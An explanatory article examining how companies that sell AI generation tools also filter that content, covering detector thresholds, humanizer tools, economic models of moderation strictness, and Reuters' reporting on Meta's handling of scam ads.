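# When the same company sells AI generation tools and filters their output

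## What does it mean for one company to make content and filter it?

Some technology companies offer tools that generate content with AI and also run the systems that decide which content reaches an audience. Google Ads, through which businesses buy advertising from Google, includes both. Google's *About Asset studio* describes a workspace where advertisers can place a product in an invented scene, edit images by typing instructions and put together video ads. Google also suggests images without being asked, based on the advertiser's web page or text already in the campaign. Google then reviews the resulting ads. According to its help page about generated images, Google applies the same content standards and enforcement to AI-made ads as to any others, and does not promise to approve what its own tools produced.

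An integrated company is one that earns money from a generation tool, either by charging for it or from its users' later purchases, and also filters the output of such tools. It may go easy on material its own customers make, since strictness costs it sales. But it also knows how its tool works, so it may be able to recognise the output better than any outsider.

### Detectors, filters and thresholds

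A generation tool produces text, images, listings, emails or ads from a user's instructions or data. A detector estimates whether AI, or a particular AI model, made an item. A filter determines whether the item is shown, ranked lower, delivered to an inbox or blocked. Enforcement is what the company does after flagging an item or account, such as removing or demoting the item, charging a higher price or banning the account. In one year, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, restricted 4.8 billion and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*.

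A filter can use a detector as one of its inputs, but it doesn't have to. According to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*, Google's Gemini models look for threats in signals such as an account's age, behaviour and campaign patterns, none of which depend on whether a person or a model drew the picture.

Most detectors, and many filters, produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a flag goes up. That cut-off is the threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, give the standard definitions. Let *s* be the detector's score for an item, between 0 and 1, and let *τ* be the threshold, so that the detector flags the item when *s* ≥ *τ*. Let *y* be 1 if AI wrote the item and 0 if a human did. Then:

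- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | *y* = 0)
- miss rate = Pr(*s* < *τ* | *y* = 1)

The false positive rate is a share of the human-written items only, and the miss rate is a share of the AI-written items only. For a filter, the same formulas hold with "unwanted" in place of "AI-written". Raising *τ* can lower the false positive rate but never raise it, and can raise the miss rate but never lower it.

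The choice of threshold matters much more for some detectors than for others. Jabarian and Imas ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from several AI models. When they raised the threshold of the commercial detector Originality.ai from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, while its miss rate on text from the model Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 42%. The false positive rate of GPTZero, another commercial detector, stayed at 0.71% throughout, presumably because it gave hardly any human passages a score in the middle of the range.

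### Three arrangements

A company can both generate content and judge it in at least three ways, which differ in what the company knows and whom its judgements affect.

A developer may try to recognise its own model's output. Google does this with SynthID, which puts a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into an image as the model generates it. A matching checker can find the pattern later. Google also attaches an openly documented label to images from its ad tools, and Google Image Search can display that label. Because the developer looks for a mark or label it added, it does not have to guess from the image's style. However, an image without a SynthID watermark may still have come from another company's model.

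A platform may screen content that its own tools helped to make, as Google does with ads. Email providers that offer to draft messages and marketplaces that write listings for sellers are in the same position. The platform's filter has to screen everything that arrives, including handmade items and the output of rival tools. The platform can also filter earlier, by choosing who gets the tool. Google lets advertisers write their own image prompts only if their account has run ads for at least 30 days and has a history of following the rules, and it excludes sensitive fields such as political and sexual advertising. AI developers do something similar when they run safety classifiers, which are models that check an AI system's inputs or outputs for forbidden content and can stop a reply.

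A vendor may sell a detector together with a tool that changes the detector's result. Products that rewrite AI text so that it reads as human, or isn't flagged, are called humanizers. The writing assistant Grammarly, for example, has a page for its *Free AI Humanizer* where users can see which parts of their writing a detector may flag as AI-generated and apply suggested rewrites to "fix it". A related feature, AI Rewriter, sorts phrases into groups such as "almost always AI" and "sometimes AI" and suggests wording that AI uses less often. Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, also agreed in June 2026 to buy the detection company GPTZero.

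A vendor that sells both an AI detector and a humanizer doesn't block text itself. Teachers, editors and employers act on the detector's verdict, and they want something different from the writers who pay for the rewrite. Some of those writers have an honest reason to use a humanizer. For example, a student who wrote every word may still fear being falsely flagged, and the vendor cannot easily tell that student from one who wrote nothing. Grammarly's *Make AI text sound natural with Humanizer* acknowledges that humanizers "might be frowned upon in certain contexts" and recommends using the product alongside features that record where a text came from.

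### AI origin and harm are separate questions

Whether AI made an item is a separate question from whether the item is harmful, fraudulent or worthless, though public argument about "AI spam" tends to confuse the two. A florist can use AI to make an honest picture of a bouquet, and a swindler can write a fraudulent ad by hand. A filter that blocked all AI images, and only those, would stop the florist's picture and let the swindler's ad through. Google Ads treats the questions separately, at least in its stated policies. Its watermark records origin, while its policy review covers an ad "regardless of how it's created".

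A filter can often work without identifying who or what made the content. Meta's *Content actioned*, a note on how the company counts enforcement, describes a hypothetical case in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once Meta has identified the link, it can remove all 10 million posts, whether a person or an AI wrote the text around it.

In some settings, readers care mostly about a text's origin. A product review is supposed to come from a customer, and a school essay from the student. Even there, "made by AI" is a matter of degree. Jabarian and Imas distinguish a text written entirely by a model, a non-native speaker's draft that a model rephrased, and a text whose grammar an app corrected, and note that institutions may want a different policy for each. Detectors respond very differently to these cases. *ARB* (2026), a set of matched texts for testing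 detectors, includes human writing that a model has reworked, and does not treat such reworking only as an attempt to evade detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, cite the results for two openly available detectors. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human text, these caught 91–94% of text generated directly by a model, but only 15–31% of human text rewritten by a model.

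A company that announces a crackdown on AI content might mean that it will demote everything a model helped make, only what a model wrote from start to finish, or only bad items, with AI origin as one sign of poor quality among many. A company that also sells AI generation tools has a particular reason to care which rule it adopts, because the broadest one would penalise people for using its own product.

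### The arms race

Producers adapt to filters that block their content. Suppose a filter starts blocking items with a certain style of wording. The producers lose traffic or sales, so they try variations until one gets through. That variation spreads, and the filter's miss rate rises even though the filter hasn't changed. The filter's owner collects examples of what got through, has people or models label them, and retrains the filter on them. The producers then start experimenting again.

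In each round, producers pay for rewriting tools, fresh accounts and failed attempts, and they may end up with a worse product. The filter's owner pays for labelling, computing and appeals. Honest people also suffer when the retrained filter catches their writing because it resembles the latest evasion.

Humanizers are the most commercial example of the cycle. Monthly public leaderboards run 11 to 14 of these tools on fixed texts and publish the scores that five to seven commercial detectors give the results. In the October 2026 round, the average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned to a tool's output ranged from 0.13 for the weakest tool to 0.96 for the strongest. Wang and colleagues also checked how the rewriting affected the content and found that every one of the 11 tools had changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that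 contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, so some of those changes did no damage, but ten of the tools still altered numbers or names in 20% or more of the documents. Tools that were better at evading detection tended to keep fewer details (a rank correlation of −0.46), but with only 11 tools the uncertainty range included zero.

Detectors change as well. Wang and colleagues also took passages from US federal agencies, had AI models redraft them in a heavily AI-like style, and ran the drafts through an openly available humanizer. With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human originals, four established detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the humanized versions. Jev, a newer general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions and had no special training for this task, caught 57%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Jev labelled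 24% of the human originals as AI. Jabarian and Imas had found a similar spread among commercial products a year earlier. After the humanizer StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while its competitor Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Jabarian and Imas expect such rankings to change, so they propose routine public audits modelled on bank stress tests.

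### What a count of removals leaves out

If 2,000 of 10,000 items are unwanted, a filter that catches 90% of the unwanted items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest stops 1,800 unwanted items, misses 200 and wrongly flags 80 acceptable ones. Moving the filter's threshold changes both rates. The other two rows below show this with invented rates that move in the same direction as real ones.

| Threshold | Unwanted items stopped | Unwanted items missed | Acceptable items wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
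|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,900 (95%) | 100 | 240 (3%) | 2,140 |
| Middle | 1,800 (90%) | 200 | 80 (1%) | 1,880 |
| Higher | 1,500 (75%) | 500 | 16 (0.2%) | 1,516 |

Moving from the middle row to the lower threshold stops another 100 unwanted items but wrongly flags 160 more acceptable ones. Moving to the higher threshold spares 64 acceptable items but lets 300 more unwanted ones through. The middle row is the best of the three only if a wrong flag does between 0.6 and 4.7 times as much damage as a miss, and that ratio cannot be calculated from statistics. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first fix the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then choose a threshold that stays within it.

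A company can also use more than one threshold. Rosen (2021) explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that Facebook set a high bar for removing posts automatically and reduced the distribution of posts it was less sure about.

How often a filter's flags are correct depends on the mix of incoming items as well as on the filter. If only 100 of the 10,000 items were unwanted, the filter in the middle row would stop 90 of them and wrongly flag 99 acceptable ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

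Now suppose the company publishes only the number of items it removed, 1,880. The next month, 5,000 of the 10,000 items are unwanted, and the filter has got worse and catches only half of them. It still wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The company removes 2,550 items and can truthfully report a 36% rise in removals, while the number of unwanted items getting through has risen from 200 to 2,500. Meta makes the same point about its 10 million spam posts. The count would jump because the attackers were clumsy that month, and could fall afterwards even if detection improved.

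Percentages can also leave out the misses. Google's ads report states that, of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed, Google stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. Elsewhere, the same page gives the figure as "over 99% of policy-violating ads", a much larger claim because violating ads include those Google never caught. In the example, a filter that stopped 1,782 of the 1,800 unwanted items it caught before anyone saw them would score 99% on the narrower measure and 89% on the wider one. Google's wider claim may also be true, but showing that would require an estimate of the ads it missed, which the report doesn't give. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines a similar figure, the share of removed items that the company found before users reported them, and acknowledges that it doesn't reflect violations Meta failed to detect.

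An error rate also depends on which items it is measured against. The 80 wrong flags in the middle row are 0.8% of all items, 1% of the acceptable items and 4.3% of the flagged items. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people had posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That was hundreds of billions of pieces of content, most of which no filter would have acted on. Meta's *Precision* describes a separate measure of how often removals are correct, in which reviewers judge a sample of the removed items again.

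A company can also estimate the misses by sampling what got through. In the example, 8,120 items pass the middle filter and 200 of them are unwanted, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 25 unwanted items. Meta uses a similar measure, which it calls prevalence, but samples views instead of items. Facebook (2019) argued that content causes harm when people see it, and that a few posts get most of the views. Rosen put the prevalence of hate speech at about 5 views in every 10,000. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how the sample is labelled. Meta's 2026 report shows the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. At an integrated company, the people who draw the sample and write the labelling rules usually work for the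 firm that sells the generation tool.

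## How does profit from generation change how strict a filter should be?

To find its most profitable threshold, a company weighs what it earns by letting a doubtful item through against what the item may cost it later. If the company also sells a generation tool, revenue from the tool adds to those earnings. A small model shows how much more lenient this can make the company, and when the effect disappears or reverses.

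### The cut-off formula

Suppose an ad is bad (fraudulent or harmful) with probability *p*. The company earns placement revenue *r* for running the ad. If the advertiser made it with the company's own tool, the company may also earn generation revenue *g* that depends on the ad running, for instance if advertisers pay for the tool per published ad. A bad ad that runs does harm *H*, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm through refunds, fines and departing users. Blocking a good ad costs the company *c* in appeals and lost goodwill, and blocking a bad one costs nothing.

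On average, then, running the ad is worth *r* + *g* − *psH* to the company, and blocking it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the rule:

block the ad if *p* > (*r* + *g* + *c*) / (*sH* + *c*)

The top of the fraction is what the company loses by blocking an ad that is certainly good, which is both revenues plus the cost of a wrongful block. The bottom is how much better off the company is blocking an ad that is certainly bad than one that is certainly good, because blocking a bad ad avoids the company's share of the harm and doesn't incur the cost of a wrongful block. If a detector's score is an accurate probability, so that 36% of the ads scored 0.36 are bad, this cut-off is the threshold *τ*.

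Let *r* = 1, *c* = 4, *H* = 20 and *s* = 0.5. Without a generation tool, the cut-off is 5/14, or 0.36. Generation revenue of *g* = 2 raises it to 7/14, or 0.50. If the company then had to bear all the harm (*s* = 1), the cut-off would fall to 7/24, or 0.29, which is stricter than the original cut-off without the tool.

Selling the tool changes the company's decision only on ads with a 36% to 50% chance of being bad. Consider 100 ads that each have a 43% chance of being bad. Running them all does about 860 of harm, of which the company bears 430 and other people bear the rest. Blocking them all would cost the company 100 in placement revenue and 228 for wrongly blocking 57 good ads, a total of 328, so a company without a tool blocks them. The tool adds 200 to the cost of blocking, which raises it to 528, so a company with a tool runs them.

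An ad with a 90% chance of being bad stays blocked in all of these cases. With *s* = 0.5, the company would knowingly run bad ads only if *g* reached 9, because *r* + *g* would then equal *sH*. With less tool revenue, someone who looked only at blatant scams would see no difference between an integrated company and any other.

### Fees that don't depend on the filter

Many customers pay for a generation tool by the month or by the draft, whether or not anything they make gets through a filter. Such a fee adds equally to the value of running an item and the value of blocking it, so it doesn't change the filter's cut-off, even if subscriptions bring in billions.

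The cut-off does move if blocked customers cancel. Suppose a customer is worth 100 in future fees, and each blocked item makes that customer 2 percentage points more likely to leave. Each block then costs the company 2 on average. If honest and dishonest customers are equally likely to leave after a block, the cut-off rises from 0.36 to 0.50, as it did with *g* = 2. If only wrongly blocked customers leave, the 2 is added to *c* instead, and the cut-off rises to 7/16, or 0.44.

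An integrated company may lose more customers over rejections, because people may be especially annoyed when a company rejects something its own tool has just produced. But a customer who never learns that the filter ranked an item lower has no reason to cancel over it, so the risk of losing customers should matter more for rejections that come with a notice than for silent demotion.

### When tool revenue makes a filter stricter

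A firm that only sells a writing tool bears little of the harm when its customers' messages fill other companies' inboxes. If it also runs the inboxes, it has to deal with the complaints, so its *s* is higher. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) make a related argument about watermarks in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. When the AI provider and the platform are one company, as when Meta and TikTok offer generation tools inside their own apps, they expect the platform to want data on how people use its technology. When the output ends up elsewhere, they expect the provider to have little reason to produce evidence that its tool was involved. A platform that wants the data may still not act on it, though. In their example of a music streaming service, AI-made songs may save the service licensing fees at first but damage its reputation and subscriptions later.

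Tool revenue can also directly increase the share of the harm that the company bears. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) analyzes this mechanism in a search engine that sends each user to one of two publishers. The engine and both publishers earn their money from advertising, and people stop using the engine if its results are poor. When the engine starts receiving a share of one publisher's ad revenue, it has a direct incentive to send that publisher more traffic than users would like. But each user is now worth more to the engine, so it loses more money when poor results drive users away.

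Which effect is larger depends on how readily users leave when results get worse. If the engine already favoured the publisher, revenue sharing reduces the bias when a 1% change in the quality of results changes the number of users by more than 1% (an elasticity above 1), and increases it when the number changes by less than 1%. If the engine was biased against the publisher, a small enough revenue share always reduces the bias. If the two publishers are identical, the engine is unbiased to begin with, and full integration makes it biased.

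The same effect can reverse the result of the cut-off formula. Suppose the company's only loss from a bad item is the revenue from ten future items, because users leave. Without a tool, those ten items would have earned 10, so the loss is the same as before and the cut-off is again 0.36. If the company also earns *g* = 2 on every item, the ten lost items would have earned 30, and the cut-off drops to 7/34, or 0.21, which makes the integrated company much stricter.

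That assumes every item comes from the company's tool. If only a quarter do, average revenue per item is 1.5 and the loss from a bad item is 15. The cut-off is then 7/19, or 0.37, for items made with the tool and 5/19, or 0.26, for everything else. The company has become stricter overall but is still more lenient with its own customers than with people who write by hand or use a rival's product. It can only do this if it can tell which items its tool made, from a watermark or its own logs.

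### Readers, advertisers and rivals

Bad content can cost a platform money even if nobody sues or fines it. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform without competitors whose users post content ranging from 0 (mild) to 1 (most extreme). A user at point *x* gains *αx* from posting, so extreme users care most about being heard. Each user also gains *v* from reading, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than their own. The platform removes everything above some level *y*.

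An ad-funded platform wants as many users as possible. It moderates if *α* is below √(2*v*), removing everything above *y* = √(2*v*). With *v* = 0.25 and *α* = 0.2, 47% of potential users join if the platform removes nothing, and they are the more extreme ones. If it removes everything above 0.71, it loses its most extreme users, but everyone else joins, which raises the share to 71%.

A platform that charges a subscription moderates under a narrower range of conditions, because the fee already keeps the mildest users away and the remaining users mind extreme posts less. When it does moderate, it does so more strictly, removing everything above √(2*v*/3), or 0.41 in the example. Cleaner content and a suitable fee together attract mild users who are willing to pay.

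Liu and colleagues then let the filter make mistakes. Once it is fairly accurate, further improvement leads both kinds of platform to relax their standard, since they can keep mild users happy while removing less. A subscription platform still gains from better technology. An ad-funded one may prefer an imperfect filter even if a perfect one is free, provided that users don't mind removals very much. Extreme users stay on the platform if their posts have some chance of surviving, and advertisers pay for them like anybody else. (The proofs of these results rest partly on numerical calculations.)

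To check the theory, Liu and colleagues had independent readers code the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. This fits the theory, but a written policy is weak evidence of what a platform enforces, and two platforms is a very small sample.

The result about subscriptions doesn't apply directly to AI writing tools. The subscribers in the model are also readers, and they pay more for a cleaner platform, while a subscriber to a tool that writes sales emails wants those emails delivered. The model also assumes that users notice extreme content and dislike it, but people can't tell a good scam ad from an honest one until they have lost their money.

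Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, add advertisers who make their own decisions. Advertisers lose reputation when their ads run on a platform with unsafe content. Users may like or dislike such content, but they all dislike ads. Stricter moderation makes the platform safer for brands, but it also changes the size of the audience. Madio and Quinn note that the blogging site Tumblr lost nearly 30% of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018. If users strongly like unsafe content and advertisers lose little from it, the most profitable policy is no moderation.

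The platform can also moderate too much. Madio and Quinn compare its choice with the one that would maximise total welfare, leaving out any pleasure users take in unsafe content. The platform moderates too much when users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers would lose a lot from it. In that case, a safer platform attracts more advertisers, and the additional ads annoy users. It moderates too little when users either share the advertisers' dislike very strongly or like the content very much.

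Advertisers sometimes punish lax platforms. Many left YouTube over unsafe content in the "Adpocalypse", and YouTube adopted a stricter policy in response. But advertisers react to content that might embarrass them, and it is less clear that an honest advertiser would leave because a platform also runs fraudulent ads under other names.

Competition between platforms doesn't reliably improve moderation. In Madio and Quinn's model, fiercer competition between two platforms for users tended to make moderation laxer, presumably because moderation brings in revenue by attracting advertisers, and a platform competing for users can't show them many more ads without losing some of them. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, by contrast, users who leave readily can make an integrated company behave better. The two results are compatible if competition improves a filter when users leave to escape junk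 but does little when they leave to escape ads.

### How hard the company looks

So far we have assumed that the company knows *p* and only has to choose a cut-off. In practice it also decides how much to spend on identifying harmful customers. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms a fee for each interaction with a user and can pay for audits that detect harmful firms. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe ones do. If the law makes harmful firms pay little of the damage, a higher fee would drive the safe firms out first, so only audits help.

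The platform then audits only if its fee is smaller than the damages it expects to pay for an interaction with a harmful firm, so a platform that bears none of the harm doesn't audit at all. This is the same condition as in the cut-off formula, where the company blocks a certainly bad item only if *r* + *g* is less than *sH*.

False positives weaken the incentive to audit, because the platform loses fees from the safe firms it blocks. Hua and Spier also assume that the platform does not charge detected harmful firms a higher price, and note that such a price would increase its incentive to keep them. In the cut-off formula, a surcharge of 2 on suspicious ads raises the cut-off to 0.50, just as tool revenue did.

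Marketplaces have a stronger reason to audit, because buyers who expect some goods to be dangerous offer less for all of them, which reduces what the platform can charge sellers. If buyers can see how carefully the platform checks and take all the harm into account, the platform may even audit more than is good for society, since it ignores the profits of the sellers it blocks. If buyers can't see the checks, the incentive is weaker, because the platform can spend less on checking without an immediate fall in prices.

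### Models with generative AI

The newest models explicitly include AI-made content. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) consider a platform that takes a commission on creators' earnings. Creators can work by hand or save money by using AI, and viewers value content less when it carries an AI label. The platform detects AI use with accuracy *β*, which is between 0.5 and 1.

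When AI content is poor, better detection raises the platform's profit because it discourages the creators whose viewers mind AI most from using it. Once AI content is good enough, better detection lowers profit because it labels content that people would otherwise have enjoyed. When all creators use AI, the platform's profit is (2 − *β*)*rv*/2, where *β* is detection accuracy, *r* is the commission rate and *v* is now the quality of AI content. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% then cuts profit by about 7%. If the platform requires creators to disclose AI use, the most profitable penalty for hiding it also falls to zero as quality rises.

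This happens even though the platform in the model doesn't sell the AI tool. Revenue from the tool would presumably give the platform another reason to be lenient. But the model only covers labelling of AI origin, so it doesn't predict that a platform would be lenient on fraud.

In other recent models, the platform has its own generator or influences how creators use one, but these models deal with supply more than with filtering. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a platform sells both AI-generated content and creators' work, and earns less on the creators' work. It ends up selling as much AI content as it can without driving a creator away. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, ask how a platform should share the revenue from its generative AI so that creators agree to let it use their content. *Content Platform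 GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that uses pay to influence whether creators use AI, work by hand or leave. A platform with such options can change how much AI content its users see without changing its filter, so the filter's record won't always show what the company wants.

### Predictions that real companies can test

| Model | Prediction | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
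| Cut-off formula | The company is more lenient with doubtful items from its own tool, and equally strict with blatant ones | Similar items from its own tool and from a rival's |
| de Cornière and Taylor | Filters get stricter after a company starts to earn from generation, if users readily leave over poor quality | The same service before and after it adds a tool |
| Liu and colleagues | Ad-funded services usually moderate but allow more, and have less reason to perfect their filters | Ad-funded services and ones that readers pay for |
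| Madio and Quinn | Strictness follows advertisers' fear of embarrassment, and competition for users can weaken it | Posts that appear next to ads, and the ads themselves |
| Hua and Spier | Platforms look less hard for harmful customers when fees are high compared with the platform's own losses | Ad platforms and marketplaces |
| Wu and colleagues | Penalties for hiding AI use fall as AI content improves, even if detection is good | One platform's labelling rules over several years |

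Placement revenue and generation revenue have the same effect on the cut-off, so a lax filter alone doesn't show that generation revenue is to blame. Ad platforms earned placement revenue long before they offered AI tools. Meta's limits on how much revenue its ad enforcement could cost, for example, are evidence about *r*. Isolating *g* requires evidence that a company filters its own tool's output differently from other tools' output, or that its filtering changed when the tool launched in a way that cheaper AI content everywhere can't explain.

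## What do an advertising platform's internal records show?

Outsiders can rarely see where a company has set its threshold, or why. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a partial exception because the news agency Reuters obtained some of its internal documents and reported on them in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles, which won a Pulitzer Prize. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote the documents between 2021 and 2025, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a reprint of the first article. Reuters chose what to quote, and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". In the replies that Reuters printed, he mostly disputed the documents' meaning rather than their authenticity.

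### The money at stake

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone told Reuters that this estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give it. The estimate also covered illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, not only fraud. Meta's staff estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year, about 4% of revenue. Meta showed such ads about 15 billion times a day, or roughly four times per daily user.

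Staff compared this income with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with higher legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months. In November 2024 they concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. In terms of the cut-off formula, staff were comparing *r* with *sH*, although fines are only one part of what a platform can lose from a scam.

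Meta planned to reduce the 10.1% share of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Meta, objects that a share of revenue can fall just because total revenue grows. The objection has some force, because hitting the 2025 target would have cut the share by more than a quarter but the dollar amount by only about a tenth. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, and 7.3% of the larger figure is still $14.7 billion.

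### Detecting scams

In 2022, Meta's staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. They hoped to reduce that to 75%.

Some of the gaps were in Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The others, which included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

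Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's systems had already flagged. A better detector would have made little difference for those advertisers unless Meta also changed how it used the detector's scores.

Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much this fall shows, because Meta's own employees had found that it failed to act on 96% of valid user reports. People who get no response may stop reporting. But the 96% figure was from 2023 and concerned messages, so reports of scam ads may have fallen because there were fewer scam ads. An estimate of how prevalent scam ads are would help show which explanation is right. Meta publishes such an estimate for nudity, but Platformer notes that no platform publishes one for scams.

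### The 95% threshold

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose that 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Under this rule, Meta would ban none of them and would keep about 800 fraudulent advertisers along with about 200 honest ones.

A high threshold for bans can be reasonable, since a ban may cut an honest shop off from most of its customers. Meta could have used a lower threshold for milder measures, such as holding an ad until the advertiser proves its identity. A threshold this high fits the cut-off formula for a company that bears little of the harm or one that puts great weight on avoiding wrongful bans, and we can't tell from the threshold alone which describes Meta.

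According to the documents that Reuters saw, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Some allowance for size makes sense, because an honest company that ran 50,000 ads would collect 500 mistaken flags if the false positive rate were 1%. But Meta could allow for size without protecting large frauds by limiting the *share* of an advertiser's ads that break the rules.

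Meta also planned for how much revenue it could lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Honest ads blocked by mistake counted towards this amount. Stone said the figure came from a revenue forecast and wasn't a hard limit. The manager in charge seems to have treated it as some kind of limit, telling colleagues "Let's be cautious" and "We have specific revenue guardrails."

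Meta's revenue-loss guardrail was small compared with its goal of cutting the share of revenue from prohibited ads by 2.8 percentage points that year. The two can be compatible, because when Meta blocks an ad, another bidder takes the space and replaces part of the lost revenue. But if fraud doubles and the guardrail stays the same, the team can remove only half as large a share of the fraud before reaching the limit.

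Santa Clara County goes further and alleges that Meta can raise the 95% threshold to hit revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't claim to know first-hand.

### Charging suspects more

From 2024, Meta charged advertisers more if they looked fraudulent but fell below the threshold, a measure it called "penalty bids". Meta auctions each ad space and adds a value for the ad's quality to each bid, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. In the complaint's example, an advertiser who bids $2 with a quality value of $2 beats one who bids $3 with a quality value of $0.50. With the penalty, a suspected scammer had to bid more to win the same auction.

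The surcharge drives some scammers out and collects more from those who remain. Stone told Reuters that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, the surcharge did not increase Meta's total revenue and was better for users than doing nothing, though probably worse than a ban. A fraudster who delivers no goods can often afford a higher price, while an honest shop wrongly suspected by Meta may not. Hua and Spier's model of platform fees predicts the same problem.

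Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices, a share that is hard to explain by the size of the account. Meta charged the company higher prices and continued to sell it ads. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but didn't say when. Reuters visited the company's registered address and found a residential street in a mountain town.

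### Staffing and the China team

In 2023, Meta laid off the entire team that dealt with advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also told safety staff to limit their use of computing power because it wanted that power for virtual reality and AI. Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these advertisers in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of it came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to tackle these ads, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). It later disbanded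 the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He described the pivot as an instruction to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, not just in particular markets (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). That is hard to reconcile with a February 2025 document in which managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said that decision was meant to focus on the worst harms worldwide.

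Whatever Zuckerberg intended, this is the closest thing in the documents to an experiment. It shows Meta could halve the problem within months using methods it already had. The rebound is harder to interpret, because Meta admitted new agencies around the time it closed the team. Half of the $240 million a year in ads from newly verified agencies broke its rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

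Meta also protected ads bought through its main Chinese partners. An ad flagged by software kept running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month, more than three quarters of it through accounts with this protection. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that a platform can measure each partner's violation rate and stop doing business with the worst ones.

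### The Ad Library and the verification playbook

Anyone can search the ads on Meta's platforms through its Ad Library. In 2024, Japanese regulators used it to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually they went four days without finding any ads that looked fraudulent.

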